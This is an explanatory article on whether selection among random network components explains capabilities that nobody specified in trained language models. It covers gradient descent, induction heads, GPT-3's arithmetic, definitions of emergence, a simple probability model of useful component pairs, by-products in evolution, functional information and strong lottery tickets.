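# Can Selection Among Random Interacting Components Explain Capabilities Nobody Specified in Trained AI Systems?

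## What is an unspecified capability, and how does training produce one?

An unspecified capability is something a trained AI system can do that neither its designers nor its training objective named. The best-known cases come from language models, which are trained to predict the next piece of a text but can also add numbers, translate between languages and pick up a new task from a few examples. A large network starts as random numbers, so it contains many accidental combinations of parts. According to one family of explanations, training keeps the combinations that happen to help. This family has no standard name, and "the selection account" is a label of convenience for it.

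Whether the account is right depends on what training does to those random numbers.

### Weights, loss and the random seed

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Text enters as lists of numbers, which the network multiplies and adds using its weights, layer after layer, to produce other numbers. A program first sets the weights at random, and nobody corrects them by hand afterwards. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that programmers specify a general method of learning from data but not how the network should reach the result.

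Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly changing every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss is a measure of error that is high when the network's outputs are bad and low when they are good.

A network with two weights is enough to show one training step. Consider a network that only chooses between "mat" and "moon" as the word after "the cat sat on the". Its weights, a and b, are applied in sequence, so the score for "mat" is their product, and the formula $p = 1/(1+e^{-ab})$ turns that score into a probability. Suppose the weights start at the random values a = 1 and b = 0.2. The score is then 0.2 and the probability of "mat" is 0.55. The next word in the training text is "mat". The usual loss for language models is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right word, which is 0.60 here and would be zero if the network were certain of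 that word. The slope of the loss is $-(1-p)b$ for a, or −0.09, and $-(1-p)a$ for b, or −0.45. Gradient descent moves each weight against its slope. With a step size of 1, a becomes 1.09 and b becomes 0.65. The score rises to 0.71, the probability of "mat" rises to 0.67, and the loss falls to 0.40.

Weight b moved five times as far as a because the change in each weight depends on the current value of the other. If the draw had given a = 0, b would not have moved on this step. If it had given a = −1 and b = −0.2, the signs of both weights would have been reversed, but the network would have behaved identically to the original, with matching scores both before and after the step.

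A computer generates random draws from a starting number called the random seed, which determines a training run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed start from different weights and can finish with different ones.

### Transformers, attention heads and circuits

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The large ones are mostly transformers, a type of network that keeps a list of numbers for every token and revises the lists layer by layer, using neurons and attention heads. Neurons, grouped in blocks called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), transform each token's numbers separately. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, a head computes an attention pattern, the proportions in which it draws on earlier tokens. These proportions vary from text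 to text, but the head computes them from weights set in training.

A component is any part of a network that can be useful or useless, such as a neuron, an attention head or a small subnetwork. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one identifiable computation.

### What next-token training leaves open

The designers of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, specified little of what it learned to do. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes eight models of the same design, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion weights, each trained on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of the training mix came from a filtered crawl of the web, and most of the rest came from selected web pages, books and Wikipedia. The designers chose the architecture, the data, the training method and a loss that depends only on the next token. The largest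 model has 96 layers with 96 attention heads in each. Nobody specified a function for any of those 9,216 heads, and no term in the loss is specific to translation or arithmetic. CSET uses the phrase "discovered, not designed" for abilities that arise in this way.

Training data can require a capability that nobody named. Web pages contain sums and translations, so a model that predicts web pages well has to predict those too. Some critics conclude that the training data specify such capabilities implicitly, an objection that bears on the selection account as a whole. The definition does not settle whether they are right.

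Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3's abilities mostly with few-shot prompting. The experimenter writes worked examples of a task into the prompt, typically between 10 and 100, followed by one unsolved case for the model to complete. The weights don't change, so any benefit from the examples arises while the model processes the text.

### In-context learning and induction heads

Researchers call this gain in-context learning. They also use the term more broadly, without reference to any chosen task, to mean that a language model predicts late tokens in a text better than early ones because it has more text to go on. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used the broader meaning in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* and traced much of the effect to one small circuit.

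Take a story in which "Mrs" has been followed by "Dursley", and in which "Mrs" has just appeared again. An induction head is an attention head that finds the earlier "Mrs" and copies what followed it, so that "Dursley" becomes more probable. The computation takes two heads in different layers:

1. In the earlier layer, a "previous-token head" copies into each position some information about the token just before it. The position of "Dursley" now also carries the information that "Mrs" came before.
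2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, "Mrs", with that information at every earlier position. The position of "Dursley" matches, receives most of the attention, and passes its token on to the prediction.

One layer cannot do this, because a head computes its attention to a position from the current token and the token at that position. The token before "Dursley" can affect attention to "Dursley" only if a head in an earlier layer has already copied information about it to that position.

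The rule works for any pair of tokens, familiar or not. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random sequences, where memorised phrases cannot help. The head must attend to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, and it must raise the probability of the tokens it attends to. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that a transformer with two layers, one attention head in each and no MLPs can learn the induction circuit through ordinary training, with no special type of head.

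Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training on text. They measured in-context learning as the difference between the loss on the 50th token of a passage and the loss on the 500th. Early in training the difference was below 0.15 nats, the unit of loss in the example with the two weights. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens it rose to about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed during the same period. Single-layer models developed neither induction heads nor the rise in in-context learning. The change left a visible bump in the overall loss curve, even though that curve averages over many thousands of tokens. It also made some predictions worse. For example, the opening paragraph of the first *Harry Potter* book has "Mrs Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears, and the models became less accurate on that first "Mrs Potter".

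Coincidence in time is weak evidence, especially because nearly all these models saw the same tokens in the same order. For better evidence, the team removed attention heads from trained models, one at a time, and measured the loss of in-context learning. In small models that consist only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, the deletions show that induction heads contribute but only suggest that they are the main mechanism. For the largest models, the team had only correlations and examples. In a model with 13 billion weights, one head that copies random sequences also connects words with their translations in English, French and German. Another, given made-up lines such as "April fish" and "grey bird", put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type, so at "January bird" it attended mainly to "April fish"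 and hardly to "grey bird".

Induction heads also form suddenly in smaller controlled experiments. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), transformers learned to complete sequences such as "A 0 B 1 A" with the label that belongs to the last letter. The loss dropped abruptly to nearly zero as induction heads formed, accuracy reached 99.99%, and the models also handled items and labels that were absent from training. The task consisted of copying from context, so the experiment shows how the circuit forms when the loss rewards nothing else. The case of Olsson and colleagues is closer to an unspecified capability, since their loss covered all of ordinary text. A general copying rule appeared because names and phrases recur in such text.

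### GPT-3's arithmetic

Addition was the example that made unspecified capabilities famous. In 2020 Brown and colleagues wrote ten arithmetic tests of 2,000 random problems each and counted only exactly correct answers. With worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model scored 100% on two-digit addition, 80.2% on three-digit addition and 94.2% on three-digit subtraction. Scores fell to about 25% with four digits and to 9–10% with five. The next largest model, with 13 billion weights, solved about half of the two-digit sums and scored less than 10% on everything else.

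To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, its developers searched the training data for the three-digit problems. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions, searching for both the plus sign and the word "plus", and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Simple lookup of those exact strings therefore can't explain the model's accuracy. Many of its wrong answers also looked like slips in a calculation, such as a failure to carry the 1. Related text may still have helped, since the search would have missed the same sum in a table or a receipt. According to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023), the accuracy of language models on arithmetic correlates strongly with how often the numbers in the problem occur in text, which one would not expect from a model that had mastered a general procedure. GPT-3 had probably learned parts of a procedure, which worked more reliably on common numbers than on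 rare ones.

Later models do better with far fewer weights. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, tested four models after next-token training, with no further training on arithmetic or following instructions. Given one worked example, the models scored between 98.5% and 100% on three-digit addition. One of them, Meta's Llama 3 8B, has 8 billion weights, fewer than the GPT-3 model that had failed. The test left out sums with a carry, where GPT-3 made mistakes. This slightly favors the newer models, but their scores still show that the task does not require 175 billion weights.

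Baeumel and colleagues also identified the MLP neurons whose activity best distinguished the digits at one position, such as the 7 + 1 in the units place of 347 + 231. They then replaced those neurons' activity with the activity of the same neurons on another problem. When the units neurons' activity came from 261 + 512 = 773, the model's answer to 347 + 231 changed from 578 to 573, so only the units digit changed, to match the other problem's. In Llama 3 8B, the swap changed the intended digit alone in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. So the model does have separate circuits for separate digits, but they only partly explain its behaviour. The circuits are also large, together containing about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer on average.

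### Three meanings of "emergent"

Papers on language models call all of this "emergent". G. H. Lewes coined the term in 1877, and writers on language models still do not agree on a definition, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) sorts claims of emergence into three types.

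**Sudden gains with scale.** In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the most widely used definition, which calls an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that performance stays near chance up to some model size and then rises well above it, so extending the trend from smaller models would not have predicted the ability. GPT-3's addition is one of their examples.

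One usage of "emergent" refers to abilities that nobody trained for, whether or not they arrived suddenly. Berti and colleagues describe a loose version, in which the word covers whatever develops implicitly during next-token training. CSET goes further and calls every ability of a neural network emergent, because designers specify only the network's simple structure and its training method.

**Internal models of the world.** The standard example is a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board. But Krakauer and colleagues note that another study described this representation as a large bag of separate heuristics, and that there was only weak evidence that the network uses it to predict moves.

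An ability can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others. GPT-3's three-digit addition fits both Wei and colleagues' definition and the idea of an ability nobody trained for. In-context learning fits only the latter, at least by the measure of Olsson and colleagues. In models with at least two layers, the gap of about 0.4 nats is nearly the same whatever the model's size, and the abrupt change happens during training. An ability can also appear only above a certain scale even though engineers trained for it directly. Wei and colleagues cite a team that trained language models to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit additions, which helped only in models with about 40 million weights or more. The Othello network involved no change of scale.

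An unspecified capability is an ability that nobody trained for, and the selection account tries to explain emergence in this sense. Sudden gains are relevant evidence because an account of how useful combinations arise should also help explain when and how abruptly they arise. Researchers dispute how many of these gains are real and how many result from the scoring method.

### Does "emergence" explain anything?

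Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, argues in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007) that calling something "emergent" labels a puzzle without explaining it. Taken literally, the usual definition (high-level behaviour that arises from many low-level elements) fits everything larger than a quark. Yudkowsky suggests deleting "emergent" from a sentence such as "intelligence is an emergent phenomenon", or replacing it with "magical", and checking whether this changes what we would predict. If it does not, the word satisfies our curiosity without adding any information.

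*Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, defends calling a property "emergent" when the parts lack it and their interaction produces it. The word gives some information, much as "recursive" does about an algorithm, because it narrows the search for further details. The definition is coherent, but it covers too much to be very useful. As one commenter there pointed out, it makes having a mass above one kilogram an emergent property of the human brain.

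Yudkowsky's essay objects to "emergence" as an explanation but accepts "X emerges from Y" when Y is a specific model with internal moving parts. Similarly, Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, would call a language model's behaviour "emergent" only when someone has identified an internal mechanism that explains it at a higher level than individual weights. Berti and colleagues adopt this standard and report that most of the 137 emergent abilities catalogued by Wei and colleagues have not been tested against it.

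Induction heads show that proposing a mechanism for in-context learning makes testable predictions, while calling it emergent does not. Olsson and colleagues tested the claim that in-context learning comes mainly from two attention heads in different layers, one of which passes the other information about the previous token. They altered the transformer so that every attention head could compare the current token with a blend of each earlier token and the one before it. This gives a single head the information it would otherwise need a second head to supply. If the mechanism is right, one-layer models should now acquire in-context learning. They did, and models with two or more layers acquired it earlier than before.

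That shows a good deal about how the finished circuit works in small models, but much less about how training produced it. Gradient descent may have strengthened a few heads that happened to start near the right behaviour, or it could have made induction heads out of almost any heads in the network. The selection account is a claim about how training produced the circuit. To pass Yudkowsky's test, it has to specify which components vary, how they combine and what decides which combinations survive, and some possible experimental result has to count against it.

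## What does the selection account claim, and what does a minimal model of it predict?

Set out in full, the selection account has four ingredients:

1. A supply of random components, which an untrained network has because its weights come from a random draw.
2. Interactions. Some components do together what none of them does alone, as a previous-token head and an induction head do when they complete a repeated name.
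3. A selection criterion, meaning the measure by which a process keeps some variants and discards others. In language-model pretraining this is the loss on the next token.
4. Retention. Whatever passes has to last long enough for later changes to build on it.

No published theory of AI capabilities seems to combine exactly these four, though comparisons between training and natural selection are common. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), for example, likens next-token training to the way evolution assembles genes into functional genomes. Two general theories of selection come closer to combining all four.

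Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, argue that stars, minerals and living things all evolve for the same reason. Each consists of many interacting units, some process keeps generating new arrangements of them, and some arrangements last longer because of what they do. They think the same reasoning applies to languages and computer code.

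In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) emphasizes retention. A system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary at random, some of its states last longer than others, and each state resembles the ones just before it. Random guessing fails the last condition because every guess starts afresh. A sieve that sorts gravel fails the first because it filters a fixed set of stones without making new ones. Arthur argues that neural networks qualify. When the loss is high, the gradient is large, so a training step changes the weights a lot and a bad state does not last. The steps are still small enough that each state resembles the previous one.

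The gradient steers these changes, so they are not purely random. Arthur concedes this and compares training to selective breeding. The comparison is loose because a breeder chooses among animals that already exist, while a gradient gives the direction toward a better network that does not exist yet.

### Hopfield, Edelman and Kauffman

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield asked whether collective effects among simple neurons have computational uses. He described a network of on/off neurons that stores memories as stable patterns of activity. If the network starts with part of a pattern, the neurons switch one another on and off until the whole pattern returns, which no single neuron could do. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly traces language models' abilities to cooperative interactions among simple components. But Hopfield's network involves no selection, because a formula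 sets the connection strengths directly from the patterns to be stored and nothing competes.

The idea of competition comes from Gerald Edelman, an immunologist who turned to neuroscience. By one textbook estimate, the human body makes at least 10¹⁵ different antibodies before it meets an infection, and then it multiplies the ones that fit the infection. Edelman thought that brains develop in a similar way, through selection "among huge numbers of variants of neural circuits". In his view, every selective system needs a way to generate diverse variants, a way to test them, and a way to amplify the successful ones.

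Ellerman (2014), in *Four Ways from Universal to Particular*, quotes these principles and adds that the variants must actually exist before selection can act on them. Some processes reach a specific result without a stock of variants, and Ellerman's example is Noam Chomsky's later theory of language learning. In that theory, a child has one general system with a few open settings, such as whether the verb comes before its object, and experience fixes them. The child doesn't start with a collection of complete grammars and discard the wrong ones. Ellerman calls this kind of process a generative mechanism. By this distinction, the selection account is wrong if the useful circuits are absent from a network at the start and training forms them step by step.

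The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman found that random networks can have some order before any selection. From 1969 onwards he simulated networks of on/off genes with random wiring and random rules. When each gene took input from only two others, the networks tended to settle into a small number of repeating patterns. Selection can therefore explain only the order beyond this. *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence* (2026) lists Hopfield and Kauffman together as support for a consensus that intelligence is emergent, but neither result shows how a process would select one kind of order over another. *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) uses Kauffman's later idea of the "adjacent possible", the limited set of states that a system can reach from its current one. It compares a model predicting the next token to a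 cell moving to one of a limited set of next states.

### A minimal model of useful pairs

The following model illustrates what the ingredients predict in the simplest case. Its numbers are invented, and it does not describe any real network.

Suppose that a network has N components and that any two of them form a useful pair with probability p, independently of all other pairs. The number of pairs is N(N − 1)/2, or roughly N²/2 when N is large. The probability that none of them is useful is then about $(1-p)^{N^2/2}$, which for small p is close to $e^{-pN^2/2}$. So

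$$P(\text{at least one useful pair}) \approx 1 - e^{-pN^2/2}.$$

With p = 0.0001, one pair in 10,000, the formula gives these values:

| Components (N) | Expected number of useful pairs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 0.125 | 12% |
| 118 | 0.70 | 50% |
| 141 | 0.99 | 63% |
| 300 | 4.5 | 99% |

In the formula, the chance that a capability appears rises smoothly with N. Yet an experimenter who trained one network with 30 components and another with 300 would probably see the capability appear suddenly, because the chances are 4% and 99%. The chance rises from 10% to 90% over a 4.7-fold increase in N, whatever the value of p. A smaller p moves this rise to larger networks without changing its shape on a logarithmic scale, which researchers usually use to plot model size.

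The climb gets steeper when a capability needs more parts. If it takes k components, the number of candidate groups grows as N to the power k, and the rise from 10% to 90% requires N to grow by a factor of only about $21.9^{1/k}$, which is 2.8 for three parts and 1.4 for ten. So the account predicts that capabilities with more cooperating parts should appear more abruptly. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) reports a related argument that performance should improve suddenly once the right interaction between specialised components is in place, using the two attention heads behind induction as its example.

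The formula gives a probability, so it also predicts differences between runs. At N = 118, about half of the networks with the same design but different random seeds would have the capability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that smooth changes in the probabilities of different training outcomes underlie the apparent breakthroughs of language models.

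Other models contain a real threshold. *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (2026) models a system whose capability is a weighted sum over its channels, each of which works better the more capable the whole system already is. A small capability grows until the channels saturate if this feedback multiplies it by more than 1, and dies away otherwise. This multiplier passes 1 at a critical number of channels, below which no capable state exists.

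We could distinguish the two models by training a hundred small networks from different seeds, each well below the apparent threshold. The feedback model predicts that none will have the capability, while the pair model predicts that about two will by chance at N = 20.

The pair model gives only the chance that a useful pair exists, and training might fail to find or keep that pair. Real components also can't combine in just any order, since an induction head has to sit in a later layer than the head that feeds it. And p may not stay fixed as networks grow, because developers usually train larger networks on more text.

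### When selection for one ability produces another

So far the model explains how a pair that lowers the loss can arise, but not how a capability nobody specified can. Four parts are enough to show when selection for one thing also produces another.

Suppose four parts, A, B, C and D, each occur in a random network with probability 0.1, independently. Any particular pair then occurs in 1% of networks. If selection keeps only the networks that have both A and B, every survivor has B, and 10% of survivors also have C. Selection for the pair A and B has therefore made the pair B and C ten times as common, though nobody selected for B and C. The pair C and D still occurs in 1% of survivors.

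In general, each part that the unselected ability shares with the selected one multiplies its probability by 1/0.1, or ten. An ability that needs five parts, three of them shared, goes from one network in 100,000 before selection to one in 100 among the survivors. If all of its parts are shared, every survivor has it, and if none are, selection doesn't change its probability.

On this account, selection therefore favours only those unspecified capabilities that reuse parts of what the selection criterion rewards. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (Nolfi, 2023) describes language models as indirectly acquiring skills that next-word prediction doesn't directly require, and the account gives "indirectly" a definite meaning. Selection among independent parts could not explain a capability that shared no components with anything the loss rewards but was still far more common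 in trained networks than in random ones, so finding one would refute the account.

These predictions depend on the parts being independent. If a network had room for only two of the four parts, selecting A-and-B would eliminate B-and-C and C-and-D. Real networks have limited capacity, so selection can suppress an ability as well as promote it.

Evolutionary biologists have argued about such by-products for decades. In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin used the example of the basilica of San Marco in Venice, whose dome rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. The spandrels are a by-product of the arches, but artists filled them with mosaics so fitting that a visitor might think the building had been designed around them. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists too readily assume that selection produced every trait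 for its present use. In the four-part example, B-and-C is half a spandrel, because selection for A-and-B also supplies B, while C still has to arrive by chance. A by-product or an old trait can also take on a new use during evolution, which biologists call exaptation. Feathers, for example, probably kept animals warm before any animal flew with them.

Bacterial metabolism is one of the few real systems in which anyone has counted how common useful by-products are. *Exhaustive Analysis of a Genotype Space Comprising 10^15 Central Carbon Metabolisms* (Hosseini, Barve and Wagner, 2015) considered every possible subset of the 51 chemical reactions at the core of the metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli*, 2⁵¹ in all. For each subset, the study computed whether a cell with only those reactions could live on each of ten foods. About one in a million could live on glucose, and about one in a hundred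 million on acetate.

Hosseini and Wagner (2016), in *The potential for non-adaptive origins of evolutionary innovations in central carbon metabolism*, then asked how often a metabolism that can live on one food can also live on another. They found that 95% of the metabolisms that can live on glucose can also live on at least one of the other nine foods. If the abilities were independent, fewer than one in 100,000 would. The abilities share most of their machinery because a cell has to turn every food into the same 13 building blocks. Every metabolism that can live on fructose, for example, can also live on glucose.

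A metabolism's chance of also living on other foods depends heavily on which food it was selected for. Of the metabolisms that can live on α-ketoglutarate, only 38% can live on any other food. Extra reactions also make a second food more likely. Among metabolisms with no reaction to spare, only 80 of the 970 that live on α-ketoglutarate can use a second food, compared with 154 of the 161 that live on glucose. These results come from computed chemistry, not experiments on bacteria, but the calculation is unusual in covering every possible configuration instead of a sample.

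In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved neural networks to report whether both the left and right halves of an eight-pixel input contained an object. In some runs selection rewarded only correct answers, and in others it also favoured short connections. The networks selected for short connections became modular, usually with separate groups of neurons for the left and right halves. The researchers then changed the task so that an object on either side was enough. The modular networks returned to perfect performance after a median of 3 generations, against 65 for the networks selected only for correct answers. This rapid adaptation was a by-product of selection for short connections, and modularity helped because the new task reused the old subproblems. The researchers hesitated to call the modularity a spandrel, since later selection for adaptability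 could increase it.

Language models have a counterpart in features that do not help predict the immediate next token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) investigates why transformers learn these features by splitting the training signal for what a network computes at a given position into three parts. The first comes from predicting the next token. The second comes from predicting later tokens, since attention heads at later positions can read what the network computed earlier. The third arises because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a circuit that training strengthens because it helps at one position also runs at all the others.

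The team tested this on an Othello transformer. Some board squares have no effect on which moves are legal next. For those squares, the direct signal was indistinguishable from zero, while the other two signals were positive. The network still represented these squares, though less reliably than the squares that do affect the next legal moves. Only the effect of shared weights is a by-product in the sense of the four-part example. When the signal comes from later tokens, the loss does reward the computation, though with a delay.

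### Functional information: how rare is too rare?

Selection can keep only what turns up. To say how unlikely that is for a given ability, Wong and colleagues use functional information, a measure that the biologist Jack Szostak and co-workers introduced. Choose a function and a minimum level of performance, and let F be the fraction of all possible configurations that perform the function at least that well. The functional information, in bits, is

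$$I = -\log_2 F.$$

A function that every configuration can perform has zero bits. If half of them can perform it, it has 1 bit, and every further halving adds another. One random network in 100 has ability A-and-B, which comes to 6.6 bits. Among the networks selected for that ability, B-and-C needs only 3.3 bits, half as many as before, because B is already there. One in a million metabolisms can live on glucose, which comes to about 20 bits, and living on acetate comes to about 27. The space of possible metabolisms is so large that around a billion of them can still live on glucose.

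The definition is simple, but the fraction is usually impossible to measure. *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations* (Adami and C G, 2021) gives the example of an HIV enzyme made of 99 amino acids. Biologists know tens of thousands of working variants, but these came from viruses, not from random sampling of all possible sequences, so they are little help in estimating how rare working sequences are. The problem is worse for a large language model. Nobody knows what fraction of all settings of its weights would let it add three-digit numbers.

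Still, the measure shows which functions are too rare to find by chance. A function with 40 bits occurs in about one configuration in 10¹². One-shot selection, which generates complete configurations at random and tests each one, would need about 10¹² attempts to find it. At a thousand tests per second, that takes 35 years. At 60 bits it takes more than 36 million years. Running many searches in parallel helps only slowly, because the reachable complexity grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts. In Arthur's example of guessing random strings of letters, a billion guesses should find a target of about six letters, and a billion searchers making a billion guesses each would get only to about twelve.

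Clune and colleagues ran into this limit with their eight-pixel networks, which had about 10⁹⁰ possible weight settings. They generated more than two billion networks at random and report that the best answered only 24% of the patterns correctly, while evolution routinely reached 93% or more. The 24% is puzzling because, on a yes-or-no task, a network that always gives the more common answer is right at least half the time. The true gap between random and evolved networks is therefore probably smaller than reported. Even so, none of the random networks came close to solving the task.

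Cumulative selection needs far fewer attempts because it keeps partial successes. Suppose the 40-bit function consists of ten parts, each of which a random attempt gets right one time in 16. Getting all ten right at once takes 16¹⁰ attempts, which is the same 10¹² as before. If the process keeps each correct part and varies only the rest, Arthur's formulas give an average of about 46 attempts, or about 151 if the parts can only be found in a fixed order. Arthur also discusses Richard Dawkins's example of guessing a 23-letter phrase from *Hamlet*. At one guess per second, guessing the whole phrase at once would take around 10²⁵ years, while keeping each correct letter cuts that to about ten minutes.

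De Domenico (2025), in *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems*, makes the same point about networks that grow in stages, using a parable from the economist Herbert Simon. Two watchmakers build watches from a thousand pieces, and customers keep interrupting them. One has to start again after each interruption, while the other first builds small, stable units, so he loses little work each time and prospers. When a process tests and keeps modules one level at a time, the total wait is the sum of the waits for each level, and the process never has to find the whole structure in a single attempt.

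All of this assumes that an unfinished version lowers the loss. If the loss falls only when all ten parts are in place, there is no partial progress to retain, and cumulative selection is no faster than guessing. It also assumes that the process rarely undoes what it has found. Arthur shows that above a certain rate of such reversals, the search is effectively random again.

Rofin and colleagues built a small task whose solution has two parts, the first of which is useless without the second. The first half of each sequence was random tokens, and the second half repeated whichever tokens had most often followed the letter A. A transformer can solve this if its first layer marks each token that comes after an A and its second layer uses the marks. This two-layer circuit formed when the training signal could travel from later predictions back to earlier positions, but not when the researchers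 blocked it. Gradient descent can thus credit a part for its contribution to a combination, even if that part has no immediate use. A process that scored each part alone could not do this. But the credit depends on the other part, as it did for the two weights in the "mat" and "moon" network.

### The law of increasing functional information

Wong and colleagues propose as a law of nature that a system's functional information will increase if many different configurations of the system undergo selection for one or more functions. They apply this law to minerals, which began with about 20 kinds that condensed around old stars and now number more than 5,900 on Earth. Functional information can increase because the range of possible configurations grows or because selection requires better performance.

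Arthur objects that selection need not produce complexity. Some organisms gain fitness by shortening their genomes, and fish in dark caves have lost their sight. Cumulative selection favours whatever lasts, which may well be simpler than what came before.

The objection works against a law of growing complexity, which is how Arthur reads the proposal, but it mostly doesn't apply to the formula. Wong and colleagues say that functions under no selective pressure may weaken, and that a shrinking genome can lose functions while the functional information of the selected function goes up. The more serious problem is that the law is close to being true by definition. F can't rise when the required level of performance goes up, so any process that improves performance also raises I or leaves it unchanged. The law does not settle whether a system keeps generating variants that perform better, which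 remains open to test.

Applied to a language model, the law would imply that functional information for next-token prediction rises during training, which is little more than a restatement of the fact that the loss falls. The law does not predict whether translation or arithmetic will improve unless the loss rewards them. Otherwise, their improvement depends on whether they share parts with abilities that the loss does reward.

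### One round of selection is a Bayesian update

Selection also has the form of a rule for learning from evidence. In biology the simplest description of selection is the replicator equation,

$$x_i^{(t+1)} \propto x_i^{(t)} f_i^{(t)},$$

where $x_i^{(t)}$ is the share of type i in generation t and $f_i^{(t)}$ is its fitness, roughly how many copies of itself it leaves. Bayes' rule says how a new piece of evidence E should change the probability of a hypothesis $H_i$:

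$$P(H_i \mid E) \propto P(H_i)\,P(E \mid H_i).$$

*Fitness and Overfitness* (Rappeport and Nitzan, 2025) treats selection and Bayesian updating as the same process. A type corresponds to a hypothesis, its share of the population to the probability of that hypothesis, and its fitness to the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis.

The four-part calculation was a Bayesian update from the probability of B-and-C to its probability given A-and-B. It kept only networks with A-and-B, but selection in practice is rarely so strict. A weaker preference, repeated over many rounds, approaches the same result. Suppose each network with A-and-B leaves ten copies for every one left by a network without it. The odds in favour of A-and-B start at 1 to 99 and grow tenfold in each round, so its share rises from 1% to 9%, then 50%, then 91%. The share with B-and-C rises more slowly, from 1% to 1.7%,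 5.5% and 9.2%, approaching a limit of 10%.

The parallel with Bayesian learning also bears on whether selection favours complexity. Bayesian learning tends to avoid hypotheses more flexible than the evidence warrants, because a flexible hypothesis spreads its probability over many possible outcomes. Rappeport and Nitzan simulated populations in which some types had more adjustable parameters than others, and found the same effect with no explicit penalty on complexity. The best performer in each generation usually came from the most complex group, but it was a different member each time, whichever happened to fit the conditions. Over the long run, the group whose complexity matched the environment usually took over.

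These simulations contain selection but no mutation, just as Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the hypotheses already on the list. A hypothesis with zero probability stays at zero whatever the evidence, and a configuration missing from the starting population never appears. If training only selected, every capability of a finished network would have to exist in full among its initial random components, but if training also generates new variants, the initial network needs to contain only a first part of the capability that already lowers the loss.

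## What can selection find among random systems without adjusting their parts?

To see what selection can do by itself, researchers draw networks at random and choose what to keep without adjusting any weights. They can keep some connections of one network and delete the rest, or draw many networks and keep the ones that pass a test. Any useful behaviour they find must already have been in the random draw, at least as a combination of its parts.

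### Good subnetworks inside an untrained network

A network with 950 weights, tiny by modern standards, contains 2⁹⁵⁰ (about 10²⁸⁶) subnetworks, because each weight can be kept or removed. A strong lottery ticket is a subnetwork that performs a task well with its weights still at their random starting values. The name comes from the earlier lottery ticket hypothesis, which is about subnetworks that researchers train after choosing them.

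*Finding Strong Lottery Ticket Networks with Genetic Algorithms* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to Zhou and colleagues, who showed in 2019 that untrained networks contain subnetworks more accurate than random guessing. In 2020 Ramanujan and colleagues went further, proposing that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork about as accurate as the whole network would be after training. They also supplied an algorithm, edge-popup, for finding such a subnetwork.

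Edge-popup gives each connection in a neural network a fixed random weight and a score that gradient descent adjusts. To process an image, the network uses only the connections with the highest scores in each layer, such as the top 10%. Because this cut-off either includes a connection or excludes it, it provides no useful gradient, so the algorithm ignores it when computing the gradient. As the scores change, connections that become among the highest-scoring in their layer replace others.

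Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Scoring*, ran edge-popup on a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons each to classify images from Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of clothing pictures in ten categories. With 90% of its connections removed and the remaining weights at their random starting values, the network labelled 77.7% of new images correctly. Networks with a random 90% of their connections removed scored 8.9%, no better than guessing.

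So the parts were already there, but edge-popup selected among them using gradient descent on 5,000 pictures, adjusting one score per weight while leaving the weights unchanged. This tests whether good combinations exist among random parts, but not whether a search without gradients would find them.

### Why good subnetworks exist

The proof that such subnetworks exist relies on how closely subsets of random numbers can add up to a target. Five random numbers between −1 and 1, such as 0.62, −0.35, 0.48, −0.81 and 0.17, have 32 subsets, and for most targets between −1 and 1, the sum of some subset is fairly close. For example, 0.48, −0.35 and 0.17 add up to exactly 0.30. For a target of −0.50, all the numbers except 0.62 add up to −0.51.

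G. S. Lueker proved the general result in 1998. As Becchetti, da Cunha and colleagues (2022), in *On the Multidimensional Random Subset Sum Problem*, state it, there is a constant C such that

$$n \ge C \log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

random numbers are enough, with high probability, for every target between −1 and 1 to have a subset whose sum lies within 2ε of it. Each extra number doubles the number of subsets, so cutting the error by a factor of a thousand always costs the same fixed number of extra random numbers. The proof follows the share of the range that subsets of the first few numbers can reach, and shows that each new number enlarges this share by a constant factor on average.

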